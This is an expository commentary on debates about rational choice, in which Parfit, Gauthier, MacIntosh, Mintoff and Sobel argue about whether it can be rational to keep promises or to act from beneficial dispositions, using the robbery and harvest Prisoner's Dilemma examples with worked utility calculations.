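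The robbery is in one way a harder case for Gauthier than the island. On the island, he could avoid telling Ruth to die by adopting principle (C), under which an act is rational if having the disposition behind it is good for the agent at the time. But in the robbery, Walter's madness protects him while he acts on it, so (C) implies that his mad acts are rational. Gauthier seems to have accepted this. In a passage Parfit quotes, he calls the madness the rational disposition for such a situation and says the actions it produces are rational. He must have meant a temporary disposition, since Walter would do better to stay sane and lose his gold than to be mad for life.

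### Whether the mad acts do any good

Gauthier defended this verdict by arguing that Walter's mad acts are good for him, because they convince the robber that threats won't work. The acts can therefore count as rational on any theory. If so, the case contains no rational irrationality. This is a fair reply to the original story, in which the robber learns that Walter is mad by watching him.

Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees Walter drink the drug and already knows what it does, which means Walter no longer has to prove that he is irrational. Before the robber leaves, Walter beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It would be better for Walter only to seem mad, but Parfit rules this out by supposing, for example, that the drug gives people a characteristic look in the eyes that Walter could not fake.

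Beating the children and burning the manuscripts now do only harm. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they result from a disposition that is good for Walter to have. With the numbers above, taking the drug remains better than handing over the gold as long as Walter can expect to do damage worth less than about 58 while mad. So Gauthier would have to call pointless acts rational even if the damage came to more than half of what the rest of Walter's life is worth to him. Parfit acknowledges that Gauthier need not call it rational for Walter to kill himself or his children, since that harm would outweigh the good that the madness does.

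Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He points out that even David Hume, who is known for demanding little of rational action, required that people try to achieve their aims. Walter is trying to frustrate his, and he might even burn the manuscripts *because* he believes that burning them is irrational. Gauthier requires only that the burning be a side effect of a useful state.

Gauthier answered that our intuitions about Walter don't matter, because "rationality" is a technical term in this debate. Parfit replies that he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. Gauthier also claimed that the robbery shows that some of our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken, which would make no sense if he were using the word in his own sense. And if he were only stipulating a meaning, his view would be trivial.

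Gauthier also held that a person who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. But Walter's policy doesn't require him to burn anything. It would work just as well if he stared at the wall the whole time, as long as threats could not influence him. Similarly, a patient can accept a treatment that will make her hair fall out without thinking that the hair loss is part of the cure. Parfit grants that Walter's mad acts "should" occur, in the sense that this is how things should be, but that doesn't commit anyone to calling the acts rational.

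Gauthier might have done better to say that a man in Walter's condition is not a fully rational person. The principle that links dispositions to acts, which Darwall calls the Inheritance Principle, is about fully rational people, so it would not apply to Walter. But Gauthier would then have to explain what makes a person fully rational without simply appealing to the benefits of her dispositions, since Walter's madness is beneficial too. He also could not define a fully rational person as one who performs rational acts. As Darwall points out, the argument would then derive the rationality of persons from the rationality of acts, and Gauthier needs to derive the rationality of acts from that of persons.

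### Whether it would pay to believe Gauthier's view

Walter needed a drug because nobody can simply decide to go mad. Becoming trustworthy might be easier, if all it took was believing that keeping promises is rational. One of Gauthier's arguments is that people would do better if they accepted his view, G, rather than the Self-interest Theory, S. He assumes that a believer in S would try to do what is best for herself with every act. Others would notice this and refuse to make agreements with her.

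Parfit replies that Gauthier has misdescribed what a believer in S would do, since under S it is also rational to acquire beneficial dispositions. Walter could have believed S all his life and still have taken the drug. He would know that he was about to act in ways that are irrational under S, but drinking the drug would itself be rational. It is less clear that drinking it would be rational under G. The benefit to Walter is not enough, because under G an act's rationality depends on the disposition it comes from. Gauthier would have to add that the act came from a beneficial meta-disposition, such as a disposition to acquire useful dispositions.

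Consequentialists, who think that the right act is the one with the best consequences, take a similar position. Their critics object that a person who is always working out how to do the most good will miss some of the best things in life, such as love and friendship, which partly consist in having other motives. The standard reply, Darwall notes, is that the theory tells people which acts are right, not what should motivate them. John Stuart Mill wrote that critics of utilitarianism often "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". Parfit defends S in the same way.

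Gauthier could still object that believers in S could not acquire the dispositions they need, because people cannot become disposed to do what they think irrational. The drug is a counterexample, since it will work even if Walter believes he is about to act irrationally. But the claim may often be true of promises. If Maria, the joiner, thought it irrational to keep a promise at a loss, she might need hypnosis to become trustworthy, whereas if she thought it rational, she could perhaps just decide to keep her word.

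She would then need a way to acquire that belief, which Parfit thinks may be no easier, since she might need hypnosis for that too. He sets this difficulty aside and supposes that it would be better for people to believe G. S would then be what he calls self-effacing. Sauchelli's *Introduction to the Collection* explains that S may imply that a person should believe some other theory, and that this is compatible with not believing S itself.

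### Why a useful theory may be false

In the first version of his argument, Gauthier started from S. According to S, if believing G can be expected to be best for people, it is rational for them to come to believe it. Gauthier concluded that G is the true theory.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that the argument fails to support G. G and S contradict each other about whether Maria should pay for the oak, so if S is true, G is false. If S is false, G might be true, but S gives us no reason to think so, because what people should believe according to a false theory is irrelevant.

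Gauthier later stopped relying on S and argued directly for G. Parfit considers whether Gauthier could instead use the premise that it is rational to accept a belief if accepting it is in one's interests. Gauthier might add that even scientists cannot prove their theories true, and can show only that it is rational to believe them.

This argument confuses two kinds of reason for belief. Suppose someone offers you 1,000 dollars to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. You have a good practical reason to get yourself to believe it, if you can. But you have no epistemic reason, meaning a fact that entails the belief or makes it likely to be true. When scientists say that it is rational to accept a theory, they mean that they have epistemic reasons for it. Gauthier has offered only practical reasons. Parfit argues that, to infer the truth of G from them, Gauthier would need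 the principle that whenever it is in our interests to believe that certain acts are rational, the belief is true.

But Gauthier himself rejects this principle. He imagines a demon who rewards people for holding various beliefs about rationality, and says it would then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit imagines the demon rewarding the belief that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Nobody would say the reward makes this belief true. The principle also fails without demons, because two people might benefit from holding contradictory beliefs about rationality, which can't both be true. Some philosophers doubt that a theory of rationality can be true or false at all, but Parfit thinks his objections survive this doubt, since these philosophers must still be able to assert one theory and deny another.

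If people benefit from believing G, Gauthier can still conclude that they have practical reasons to believe it. But he set out to show that acting morally is rational. This conclusion would show only that it is useful to think so, and the belief might be false.

### Success in action and truth in belief

Gauthier's best answer is in *Assure and Threaten*, where he argues with an objector who he says might be Parfit. The objector grants that it is good to be able to give sincere assurances, and that a person who knows she is rational can give one only if she believes she will have sufficient reason to honor it. But the objector thinks this belief is often false, and that it is rational for her to talk herself into it even then. He therefore holds that it is sometimes not rational to deliberate rationally.

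The objector thinks that a person may be better off reaching the *wrong* conclusion about what to do, even if she is able to reach the right one. This differs from the familiar and harmless claim that shortcuts can help people decide well. A chess player with two minutes left will choose better moves by using rules of thumb than by trying to work everything out, but the rules help her because they lead her to good moves. As Gauthier puts it, he is warning people against emulating ideal deliberators, not against their own weaknesses.

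Gauthier thinks this position is attractive because of a supposed parallel between action and belief. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone came to hold it. Methods of inquiry are meant to find the truth but can fail, and a belief is rational if appropriate methods support it. So it might be useful to hold an irrational belief. The objector says much the same about action, with success in place of truth. An act is successful, in this sense, if nothing else the agent could do at that moment would make her life go better. Deliberation is meant to find successful acts, and an act is rational if that kind of deliberation supports it. An agent may benefit from being someone who deliberates differently, but that doesn't make her acts rational.

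The parallel is inexact even on the objector's own terms. Someone can see that he would be better off with a belief that the evidence doesn't support, and can sometimes bring himself to hold it by indirect means. But he cannot see, when he acts, that he would be better off with an act that deliberation aimed at success doesn't support, because if he saw this, such deliberation would support the act. Any benefit must come from something else, such as other people's knowledge that he is willing to act this way. Gauthier thinks the objector still has a partial parallel, so he goes on to ask why we should accept even that.

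The agent wants her life to go well. Her way of deliberating affects this through the acts it leads her to choose and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. So Gauthier proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it does the most overall to make her life go well, and that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. He still thinks there is a truth about which acts are rational, but on his view an act can be rational even when the agent knows that another would be better for her from then on.

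This argument is better than the earlier ones. Gauthier claims that the rationality of deliberation consists in its usefulness. He does not rely on S, so Kagan's objection doesn't apply, and he does not argue that G is true because it is useful to believe it.

He admits that the objector's position is consistent and does not claim to have refuted it. He claims only that it is a mistake to treat rational deliberation as self-defeating if there is an account on which it isn't. In a footnote he concedes that his own account may only minimize the self-defeat.

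Parfit would not accept that self-defeat is a fault here. S gives each person one substantive aim, that her life go as well as possible, and does not make being rational a second. If people do badly because they remain purely self-interested, they have failed to change themselves as S recommends. Parfit compares them to a patient whose doctor tells him to move to a healthier climate. The doctor can't be criticized if the patient refuses to move and dies.

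Gauthier's demand that a theory not be self-defeating also looks odd when we apply it to reasoning about what is true. He agrees that reasoning well could be a curse if somebody directly rewarded bad reasoning, but says that no theory could avoid this. Parfit points out that a theory could easily avoid it by counting reasoning as rational whenever it is in the reasoner's interests. Nobody would think that this improved the theory. Gauthier can reply that reasoning is held to a standard of truth, while single acts have no comparable standard of their own. But then his demand has force only for someone who has already given up the parallel between action and belief, so it cannot be a reason for giving up that parallel.

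Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act. If we assess a course by comparing its outcome with those of other courses, we should presumably assess an act by comparing its outcome with those of other acts. Gauthier therefore needs to show that every act in a rational course is itself rational. The only argument Levy finds for this is that people do better overall by sticking to rational courses, which could be true even if some of the acts in those courses were irrational. Levy has found a real gap, but Gauthier rejects Levy's presumption about acts when he denies that success is the standard for them.

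In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier that the correct theory of rationality is the one that best advances the aim of rationality when people obey it. But he finds problems in Gauthier's own theories, including the 1994 one, and proposes that it can be rational to change one's aim if doing so advances the original aim. The agent could then act on her new aim without being irrational. This would not help Walter, who still wants to preserve his manuscripts when he burns them. He would need a drug that made him want them burned.

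Gauthier does not discuss the robbery in *Assure and Threaten*, but his new test for honoring assurances seems to let him handle the case. Under this test, an earlier act can restrict what it is rational to do later only if the agent could not have performed it while intending to do otherwise later. Maria could not have sincerely promised to pay for the oak while intending not to pay, but Walter could have swallowed the drug while intending to leave his manuscripts alone. Swallowing it therefore does not restrict what he can rationally do later, and it is rational for him to do whatever is best for him now, which is not to burn the manuscripts. Gauthier can then agree with Parfit about Walter and go on defending promises, but he has to give up the claim that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that is good to have.

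## The harvest promise: dropping a cooperative disposition once it has worked

Gauthier could give up the case of Walter's burned manuscripts without much loss, because he wanted to defend keeping agreements. His usual example, adapted from David Hume, involves two farmers, here called Frank and Nell. Frank's crops will be ready next week and Nell's a week later, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. Nell will help Frank if she expects him to help her in return. But by the time her crops are ready, he will already have had her help, and helping her will only mean more work for him.

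Frank is selling the farm when the harvest is in and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to run into anyone from the neighborhood, so he doesn't have next year's harvest or his reputation to think about, as he normally would. He has nothing against Nell, but he doesn't care how she gets on. He is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity, so he cannot fool her. If Frank always does what will be best for himself from then on, Nell will see that he won't return her help, and both of them will harvest alone.

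This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose a farmer's utility is 1 for getting help and giving none, 2/3 if they harvest together, 1/3 if each harvests alone, and 0 for giving help and getting none. In the table, Frank's utility comes first in each pair.

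| | Nell helps | Nell doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Frank helps** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Frank doesn't help** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

In both columns Frank does better by not helping, and in both rows Nell does too. In the story Nell has to decide first, so only Frank could take help and give none. But Nell can predict that he would, so she doesn't help him, and they end up with 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3.

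### When constrained maximization pays

Frank is a straightforward maximizer, someone who always picks the act with the highest expected utility at the time. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argued that an agent like Frank would do better as a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people disposed to cooperate, even when defecting would yield more utility, and defects against everyone else.

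Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, simplifies Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer for cases like this one: she cooperates if and only if she expects to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated. If the other person will cooperate with probability $x$, cooperating is worth $2x/3$ to her and harvesting alone is worth 1/3, so she cooperates when $x$ is above one half. Unlike her, a straightforward maximizer compares cooperating with exploiting the other person, and he never cooperates because exploiting is always worth more.

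Gauthier's first argument assumes that everyone is transparent. Let $u''$ be the utility of cooperating, $u'$ the utility of mutual defection, and $r$ the share of constrained maximizers in the population. A straightforward maximizer finds nobody willing to cooperate with him and gets $u'$. A constrained maximizer gets $u''$ when she meets another constrained maximizer and $u'$ otherwise, so she expects $ru'' + (1-r)u'$. This is greater than $u'$ as long as there are any other constrained maximizers. With the farmers' utilities and a population split evenly between the two types, she expects 1/2 and he expects 1/3.

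People who are only translucent make mistakes about each other, so Gauthier's second argument needs two more numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect. Let $q$ be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one takes him for one of her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her. If this doesn't happen, both defect. Exploiting is worth 1, and the victim gets 0. A constrained maximizer can then expect

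$$EU(\text{CM}) = r\,[\,pu'' + (1-p)u'\,] + (1-r)(1-q)u' = u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)qu'$$

and a straightforward maximizer can expect

$$EU(\text{SM}) = r\,[\,q + (1-q)u'\,] + (1-r)u' = u' + rq(1-u')$$

Both start from $u'$, which is what they would get if nobody ever cooperated. The constrained maximizer gains from recognizing her own kind and loses when someone exploits her, while the straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting others. Constrained maximization pays better if the first expression is larger than the second, which is to say if

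$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}$$

With $u' = 1/3$ and $u'' = 2/3$, the right-hand side is $2 + (1-r)/r$. If half the population are constrained maximizers, $p/q$ must be greater than 3. Suppose that two constrained maximizers recognize each other six times in ten, and that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit one of them once in ten meetings. Then $p/q$ is 6, and

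$$EU(\text{CM}) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 - 0.017 \approx 0.417 \qquad EU(\text{SM}) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.033 \approx 0.367$$

So a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward one, though not by much. The advantage would disappear if the chance of exploitation rose from 0.1 to 0.2. It would also disappear if the share of constrained maximizers fell to one in five, because they would meet too many people ready to exploit them and too few they could cooperate with. When everyone is transparent, a constrained maximizer never does worse than a straightforward one. When people are translucent, she does better only if enough others are constrained maximizers too, so Gauthier's argument doesn't show that the first honest person in a dishonest town would benefit from honesty.

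### Choosing a disposition while others choose theirs

The derivation treats $r$ as a constant. Gauthier imagines an agent who picks a disposition while everyone else's stays the same. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if other people's dispositions change too. If an agent believes that certain other people's dispositions depend on his own, he can't work out which disposition is best for him by holding theirs fixed.

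Sobel also denies that the same disposition must be best for everyone, even if everyone is transparent. In his three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and Level is a straightforward maximizer who will confess. Row gets 3 if he and Column keep quiet, and 2 if all three confess. Because Row does better by cooperating with Column than if nobody cooperated, on one reading of Gauthier's definition he will keep quiet even though Level confesses. Column will do the same. Level benefits from their restraint and would lose by becoming a constrained maximizer himself. But if Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would confess too, and Row would get only 2.

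On the first point, Mintoff argues that Gauthier is inconsistent. Gauthier says that people deciding whether to cooperate must take account of how the others will respond, but he drops this requirement when they decide what kind of person to be. Gauthier can answer that this second choice is only a heuristic device, but Mintoff replies that the device then has the same problem. The objection identifies a real gap in the argument that constrained maximization is rational for a given person, but the inequality still holds as a statement about which people do better in a population with a given mix of dispositions.

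Mintoff's other objection is that two constrained maximizers might never start cooperating. Each cooperates only if she expects the other to, and knowing this about each other doesn't imply that either expects cooperation. Both may wait for the other to cooperate first, so $p$ could be zero even among people who read each other perfectly. One could try to fix this by defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers, but that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggests defining them by what they would do if they moved second and had already received the other's cooperation. Mintoff objects that a trustworthy but untrusting person would always repay help but never risk giving it first. People who used Campbell's definition to choose whom to cooperate with would cooperate with her while knowing that she wouldn't cooperate with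 them.

The harvest avoids this problem because Nell goes first, so Frank will have seen her help him and doesn't have to guess whether she will. She has to be able to tell that he will repay her, and he has to be someone who will. The harvest is therefore a better test of Gauthier's view than the simultaneous game. The remaining question is whether a rational man in Frank's position would repay her.

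### MacIntosh's dilemma

Suppose Frank becomes a constrained maximizer and sincerely promises to help Nell with her harvest. Nell sees this and spends a week harvesting his crops. His crops are now in the barn and hers are ready to harvest. Does his disposition still benefit him?

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that Frank's cooperative disposition is no use to him once Nell has helped him. Last week it could cause her to help him, but now it can only cause him to help her, which he would rather not do. Frank has learned nothing new, since he knew all along that this moment would come, but his disposition no longer has the same effects. If it was rational for him to acquire it for its effects, it is now rational for him to get rid of it for the same reason.

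If Frank's disposition is revocable, he will drop it once Nell has helped him, so it gives her no assurance. If it is irrevocable, she can trust it, but when Frank then helps her, the disposition makes him do it even though he has no reason to. MacIntosh calls such behavior irrational, or perhaps non-rational, since Frank isn't really in control of it.

The second half of the dilemma depends on how the disposition works. On Parfit's view, a strong disposition doesn't make an act involuntary. But MacIntosh has a more specific case in mind, in which Frank still wants exactly what he wanted before, which is to get help and give none. Nothing Frank wants favors helping Nell, so if he helps her anyway, it seems that only the force of the disposition could explain it.

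MacIntosh then considers what Gauthier might have meant. He uses (a) for the ordinary view that a choice is rational if it maximizes expected utility, and goes through several alternatives. His lowercase labels are unrelated to Parfit's (A), (B) and (C).

On reading (b), a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that the agent maximizes expected utility by adopting. When Frank was talking to Nell, he maximized expected utility by adopting a cooperative disposition. But now that she has helped him, he would maximize it by adopting a disposition to defect. So (b) implies that he should do that and leave her to harvest alone.

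Under reading (c), a choice is rational if it agrees with the disposition that it maximized expected utility to adopt *for that choice*. Frank became cooperative to settle what he would do when Nell's crops were ready, so (c) seems to imply that he should help. But after she has helped him and before he decides, it would maximize expected utility to adopt a disposition to refuse, and that disposition would also be for the same choice. So (c) supports both helping and refusing. MacIntosh thinks Frank should follow the later disposition because it reflects his present circumstances. He admits that cooperating might be both free and rational if (c) counted only what it was rational to adopt before the other person acted. Gauthier could stipulate this, but he would then need a reason for preferring the earlier date other than that it gives the answer he wants.

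On reading (d), a choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that maximizes expected utility *overall*. A disposition that leads to helping Nell gets Frank 2/3, while one that leads to defecting gets him 1/3. MacIntosh replies that "overall" can only mean from now on. Before Nell helps, the best disposition from then on is a cooperative one that Frank won't revoke, but after she has helped, the best disposition is to defect.

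This reply to (d) is too quick, because "overall" could also mean over the whole course of the agreement. The question would then be which lasting pattern of choice serves Frank best from beginning to end. Being cooperative until he has had his help and then defecting is worth 1/3 to him, not 1, because Nell would have seen that pattern. Frank's evening of reconsideration would be a bad part of the pattern we are assessing. But (d) would then require Frank to act on the pattern that was best to have, even though he could now depart from it without losing anything. MacIntosh would ask why a man who cares only about how well he does should follow (d).

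On a further reading, (e), a choice is rational if it follows from a commitment that the agent had to make to gain an *earlier* advantage. Frank could get Nell's help only by committing himself to helping her, so on (e) it is rational for him to help her. MacIntosh answers that to get the benefits of defecting, Frank must also commit himself to defecting. But those benefits don't come before the defection, and Frank can get them without any commitment, just by staying at home. So (e) holds up better than the other readings, and it is close to the view Gauthier later held.

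### Gauthier's test of 1994

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier starts from what Frank could have chosen when he spoke to Nell. Frank could sincerely assure her that he would help and later do so, or he could give no assurance and harvest alone. He would have done better still by assuring her sincerely and then not helping. He could do each of these things, but he couldn't *choose* to do both, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to honor it. The best course he could choose was therefore to give the assurance and keep it, and Gauthier takes this to be a reason for helping Nell.

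An objector might grant that this is a reason to help but say that Frank has a better reason to stay at home. Gauthier replies that Frank would have known this last week, so he would have believed that he wouldn't help Nell and couldn't have given the assurance. The objector might then suggest that the reason to help is the stronger one when Frank makes the promise but the weaker one when he has to keep it. But Frank would have foreseen this change too. He could have been sincere last week only if he believed that the reason to help would still be the stronger one when Nell's crops were ready.

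To turn this into a rule, Gauthier calls an act *intentionally compatible* with a person's earlier acts if she could have done each of them while consciously intending to do this one later. For example, staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket to Boston, since a person can buy a ticket without intending to use it. But Frank, like Maria, could not have given his word sincerely while intending to break it, so refusing is incompatible with what he has done.

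If only compatible acts were rational, people would have to keep every sincere promise, including very silly ones. Gauthier imagines someone who promises to meet a friend the next day whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The friend will hardly mind if he doesn't turn up. Breaking the promise would surely be rational, but it is incompatible with having made it.

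Gauthier first repairs the rule by requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were *rational*. The man's promise was not rational, so it would no longer bind him. But the repaired rule releases people from their commitments too easily. Suppose Frank offers Nell $100 for an old plow worth at least that much to him, when he should have known she would take $50. She hands over the plow, and he then realizes he offered too much. His offer was not rational, because a lower one would have worked, so the repaired rule allows him to pay her nothing. Anyone who knew Frank thought like this would refuse to trade with him, and he would lose many purchases worth making even at the higher price.

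So an assurance should not count as foolish merely because a better one was available. According to Gauthier, it is foolish if the agent could expect to do better by giving no assurance. The man with the interview would have done better to promise nothing, so he can break his promise. Frank would rather have the plow for $100 than go without it, so he must pay.

The general test is the one Gauthier applied to the farm lane. A person whose earlier act restricts her should accept the restriction if the best act it allows leaves her at least as well off as she would have been without any such commitment. Otherwise she is free to do whatever is now best for her. Frank gets 2/3 by helping Nell and would have got 1/3 if he had promised nothing, so it is rational for him to help. The 1 he could now get by staying at home is not part of the comparison.

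Gauthier adds that Frank can give a sincere assurance that he will help only if he leaves refusing out of his deliberations. Being confident that he will choose to help is not enough. If he intends to consider refusing when the time comes, and to refuse if that looks best, he already has a conditional intention to refuse, which makes his assurance insincere.

The test can prevent an exchange that both people expect to gain from, as Gauthier shows in an example where the value of cooperation depends on luck. Suppose Frank has a one in five chance of hurting his back, in which case helping Nell would leave him with 0. Otherwise he gets 8 from exchanging help. If he harvests alone, he gets 5. Before he knows how his back will be, he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 from the exchange, so it is worth making. But if he does hurt his back, helping will leave him worse off than if he had never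 promised, so under the test he should not help. He can therefore sincerely promise only to help if his back holds up. Nell gets 10 if both of them help, 0 if only she does, and 9 if she refuses to help him. His conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, which is less than 9, so she turns it down.

So Frank gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and Nell gets 9 instead of 10, because Frank cannot bind himself to a promise that might turn out badly. Gauthier's older view allowed Frank to make that promise and to keep it whatever happened to his back. Gauthier recovers some of these deals by letting people treat a risky assurance as part of a policy that benefits them on the whole. This may help a farmer with many harvests behind him, but it will not help someone whose first big agreement is also his last. Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons can ensure that a person who acts on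 them will expect her life to go best from every point in time.

MacIntosh thinks that the 1994 test also fails to make it rational to keep promises. Once Nell has helped, Frank can form a new intention not to help her. Forming it and carrying it out would leave him better off than if he had never formed it, so the theory should count this as rational. This isn't convincing as an objection to the test itself, because Frank could not have given a sincere assurance while planning to change his intention as soon as he had Nell's help. The change of mind is therefore incompatible with his earlier assurance, just as the refusal would be, and the test rules out both.

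But the objection is stronger if we apply it to Gauthier's reason for adopting the test. He argues that this way of deliberating is rational because a person's life goes better if she uses it. That was true of Frank last week, but now his life would go better if he deliberated as a straightforward maximizer. MacIntosh points out that Frank's desires, by which we are supposed to judge ways of deliberating, have not changed. Gauthier answered in correspondence that a person whose commitments would lapse like this never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that anyone whose aims stay the same can have a way of deliberating that won't lapse.

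### An intention that Frank could revoke but doesn't

The dilemma divides dispositions into those that a rational agent will drop once they have worked and those that he can't drop. It seems to leave out a disposition that he could drop but has no good reason to reconsider. In *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, Mintoff (2000) uses an idea of this kind to answer MacIntosh. He argues that constraint can be both rational and voluntary on an account of rational intention that philosophers have increasingly accepted for independent reasons.

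Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002) sets out an account of intention taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. On this account, an intention has three features. It controls what a person does if it lasts until the time to act and nothing interferes. She also reasons from it, working out what else she must do to carry it out and avoiding plans that conflict with it. Finally, it is *stable*, meaning it tends to persist without reconsideration, though relevant new information can lead her to think again.

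Stability may give Frank a way to avoid both halves of the dilemma. He can still change his mind, so he helps Nell by choice. But he promised his help to get hers, and he got it. Since nothing has happened that he didn't expect when he made the promise, he doesn't change his mind.

Mintoff finds a rule of this sort in Gauthier's older work. Suppose it is rational to adopt a disposition to act in a certain way when a condition is met, and the condition is then met. Acting on the disposition is rational as long as nothing relevant has changed, apart from what had to change for the condition to be met. This rule restricts what Darwall calls the Inheritance Principle. It also shows where Gauthier and MacIntosh disagree. They agree that Frank's disposition was useful last week and isn't useful now. MacIntosh thinks this change is a reason to drop it, but under Mintoff's rule the change doesn't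 count, since the disposition stopped being useful only because it worked.

Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who reviewed *Morals by Agreement*, thinks rational people are more willing to change their plans than this, and are prepared to revise an intention when a lot is at stake and they have relevant new information about how things will turn out. He was thinking of threats that had failed, whereas Frank's promise succeeded. But if the test is whether a disposition can still serve the purpose its owner acquired it for, Frank's disposition fails too, because it has already served that purpose.

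Frank might still reconsider. Suppose he can't sleep the night before Nell's harvest and goes over the whole matter again. A stable intention is one he is unlikely to reopen, but that doesn't mean he will find a reason to keep it once he has. If his only reasons come from his preferences, he will see that he should stay at home.

To avoid this, one could hold that the intention is itself a reason for helping. Mintoff calls this a commitment account and counts Gauthier's 1994 view as an example. Sobel, whom Mintoff quotes, objects that on Gauthier's theory adopting an intention makes the intended act rational "just like that", and says a critic might call this magic. If Frank could give himself a reason to do something merely by intending to do it, he could easily justify almost anything. Gauthier's test blocks many such cases by requiring that the assurance left him better off, but it doesn't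 explain where the new reason comes from.

Mintoff supports the commitment account mainly by arguing against its rivals. One is Sobel's suggestion that people may be able to make irrevocable decisions. A woman who doesn't want to answer the door could handcuff herself to the stove, and perhaps she could do something similar mentally. At the time of action she would have no alternatives, so what she did would trivially be the best thing open to her. Mintoff answers that she would not have formed an intention. She might be struggling to reach the door. She couldn't reconsider, even if she realized that she had made a terrible mistake, and she wouldn't be basing any further plans on her inability to answer it. She would have been in charge only until she locked herself in. This supports MacIntosh's claim that an irrevocable disposition does not give us rational action.

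Mintoff prefers a proposal based on work by the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro. A person forms an ordinary intention and also makes herself unable to revoke it, for example because the intention keeps her from considering the reasons against it. She still wants to do what she intends, and she still plans around it. Frank, for instance, would be unable to lie awake thinking about whether to help Nell. That would make him trustworthy, but it is less clear whether we should call him rational for it, since he would keep his intention without having answered the reasons against it.

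### Coming to want to help

MacIntosh's own solution, in *Preference's Progress*, is to drop the assumption that Frank's preferences stay the same and argue that Frank should change them. Last week Frank wanted above all to get help and give none. He could see that Nell wouldn't help a man with that preference, so it would have served him better to prefer helping those who help him. If he acquires this preference, Nell will see it and help him. When her turn comes, he will repay her because that is what he most wants to do.

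On MacIntosh's theory, a choice is rational if it maximizes expected utility by the rational preferences the agent has when choosing, and preferences are rational if having different ones would not satisfy them better. Frank maximizes expected utility twice, first by his old preferences when he changes them and then by his new ones when he helps Nell, so he never has to hold himself back. He also has no reason to return to his old preferences, because doing so would keep him from doing what he now wants to do.

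Frank's new preferences must help satisfy his old ones, because the point of changing them is to get Nell to do something he originally wanted. He can't make himself better off just by deciding to value growing turnips above everything else, since utilities only represent what a person prefers and how strongly.

It is hard to say which preferences would work. In the harvest, Frank could rank mutual help first, above getting help and giving none. He will see whether Nell has helped, and if she has, he can get what he most wants by helping her. But suppose two people with this ranking must each choose without knowing the other's choice. Each assigns a value of 40 to mutual cooperation, 30 to exploiting the other, 20 to mutual defection and 10 to being exploited. If there is an even chance that the other will cooperate, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and defecting is worth 0.5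 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. So neither person has a reason to favor either option, even though both most want mutual cooperation.

MacIntosh therefore proposes a more detailed ranking, from most to least preferred:

1. to defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally
2. for both people to cooperate
3. to cooperate with people whose first two preferences are like these
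4. to exploit such people
5. to cooperate and have the other person defect

Two people with these preferences have no reason to defect under the first item, and each would rather cooperate with the other than exploit them. So they can cooperate in secret without guessing what the other will do. They also avoid Mintoff's complaint about Gauthier's constrained maximizers, that each has to wait for the other to begin.

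MacIntosh presents this as a way to show that being moral can be rational. He argues that Frank, having changed his preferences, does the right thing because he now cares about doing it, while a selfish man would do it only from fear of a penalty. But the first item on the list is not very moral, because if Nell were disposed to help everyone regardless of how they treated her, Frank would prefer to take her help and give nothing back.

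A more basic problem is whether Frank can change his preferences just because it would be useful. MacIntosh accepts that some people would need a hypnotist or a pill. But he thinks a fully rational person's desires would change without such help, much as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. If rationality requires her to have different desires, she will come to have them, and it is a failure of rationality if she doesn't. On this view Frank wouldn't even need to will the loss of his old disposition. However, MacIntosh assumes that the usefulness of a desire is a reason to have it, and not merely a reason to want to have it.

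Sobel rejects this assumption. He holds that a preference is rational if it would survive ideally thorough reflection on its object, leaving aside the consequences of having the preference. Suppose that only people who don't want wealth get it. A person who knows this would benefit from no longer wanting wealth. But she may still want it after thinking at length about what wealth is and what it makes possible, and Sobel sees nothing irrational in her desire. The distinction between the benefits of having a preference and the merits of its object resembles the one between practical and epistemic reasons for belief. If Sobel is right, Nell's willingness to help men who want to repay her doesn't make repaying her any more worth wanting.

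MacIntosh can answer that beliefs aim at truth, while desires, on the view he shares with Gauthier, have no comparable standard to meet. Someone who thinks no desire is irrational in itself has little reason to object when Frank exchanges one desire for another. This is a fair reply to followers of Hume, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks some things are worth wanting for their own sake.

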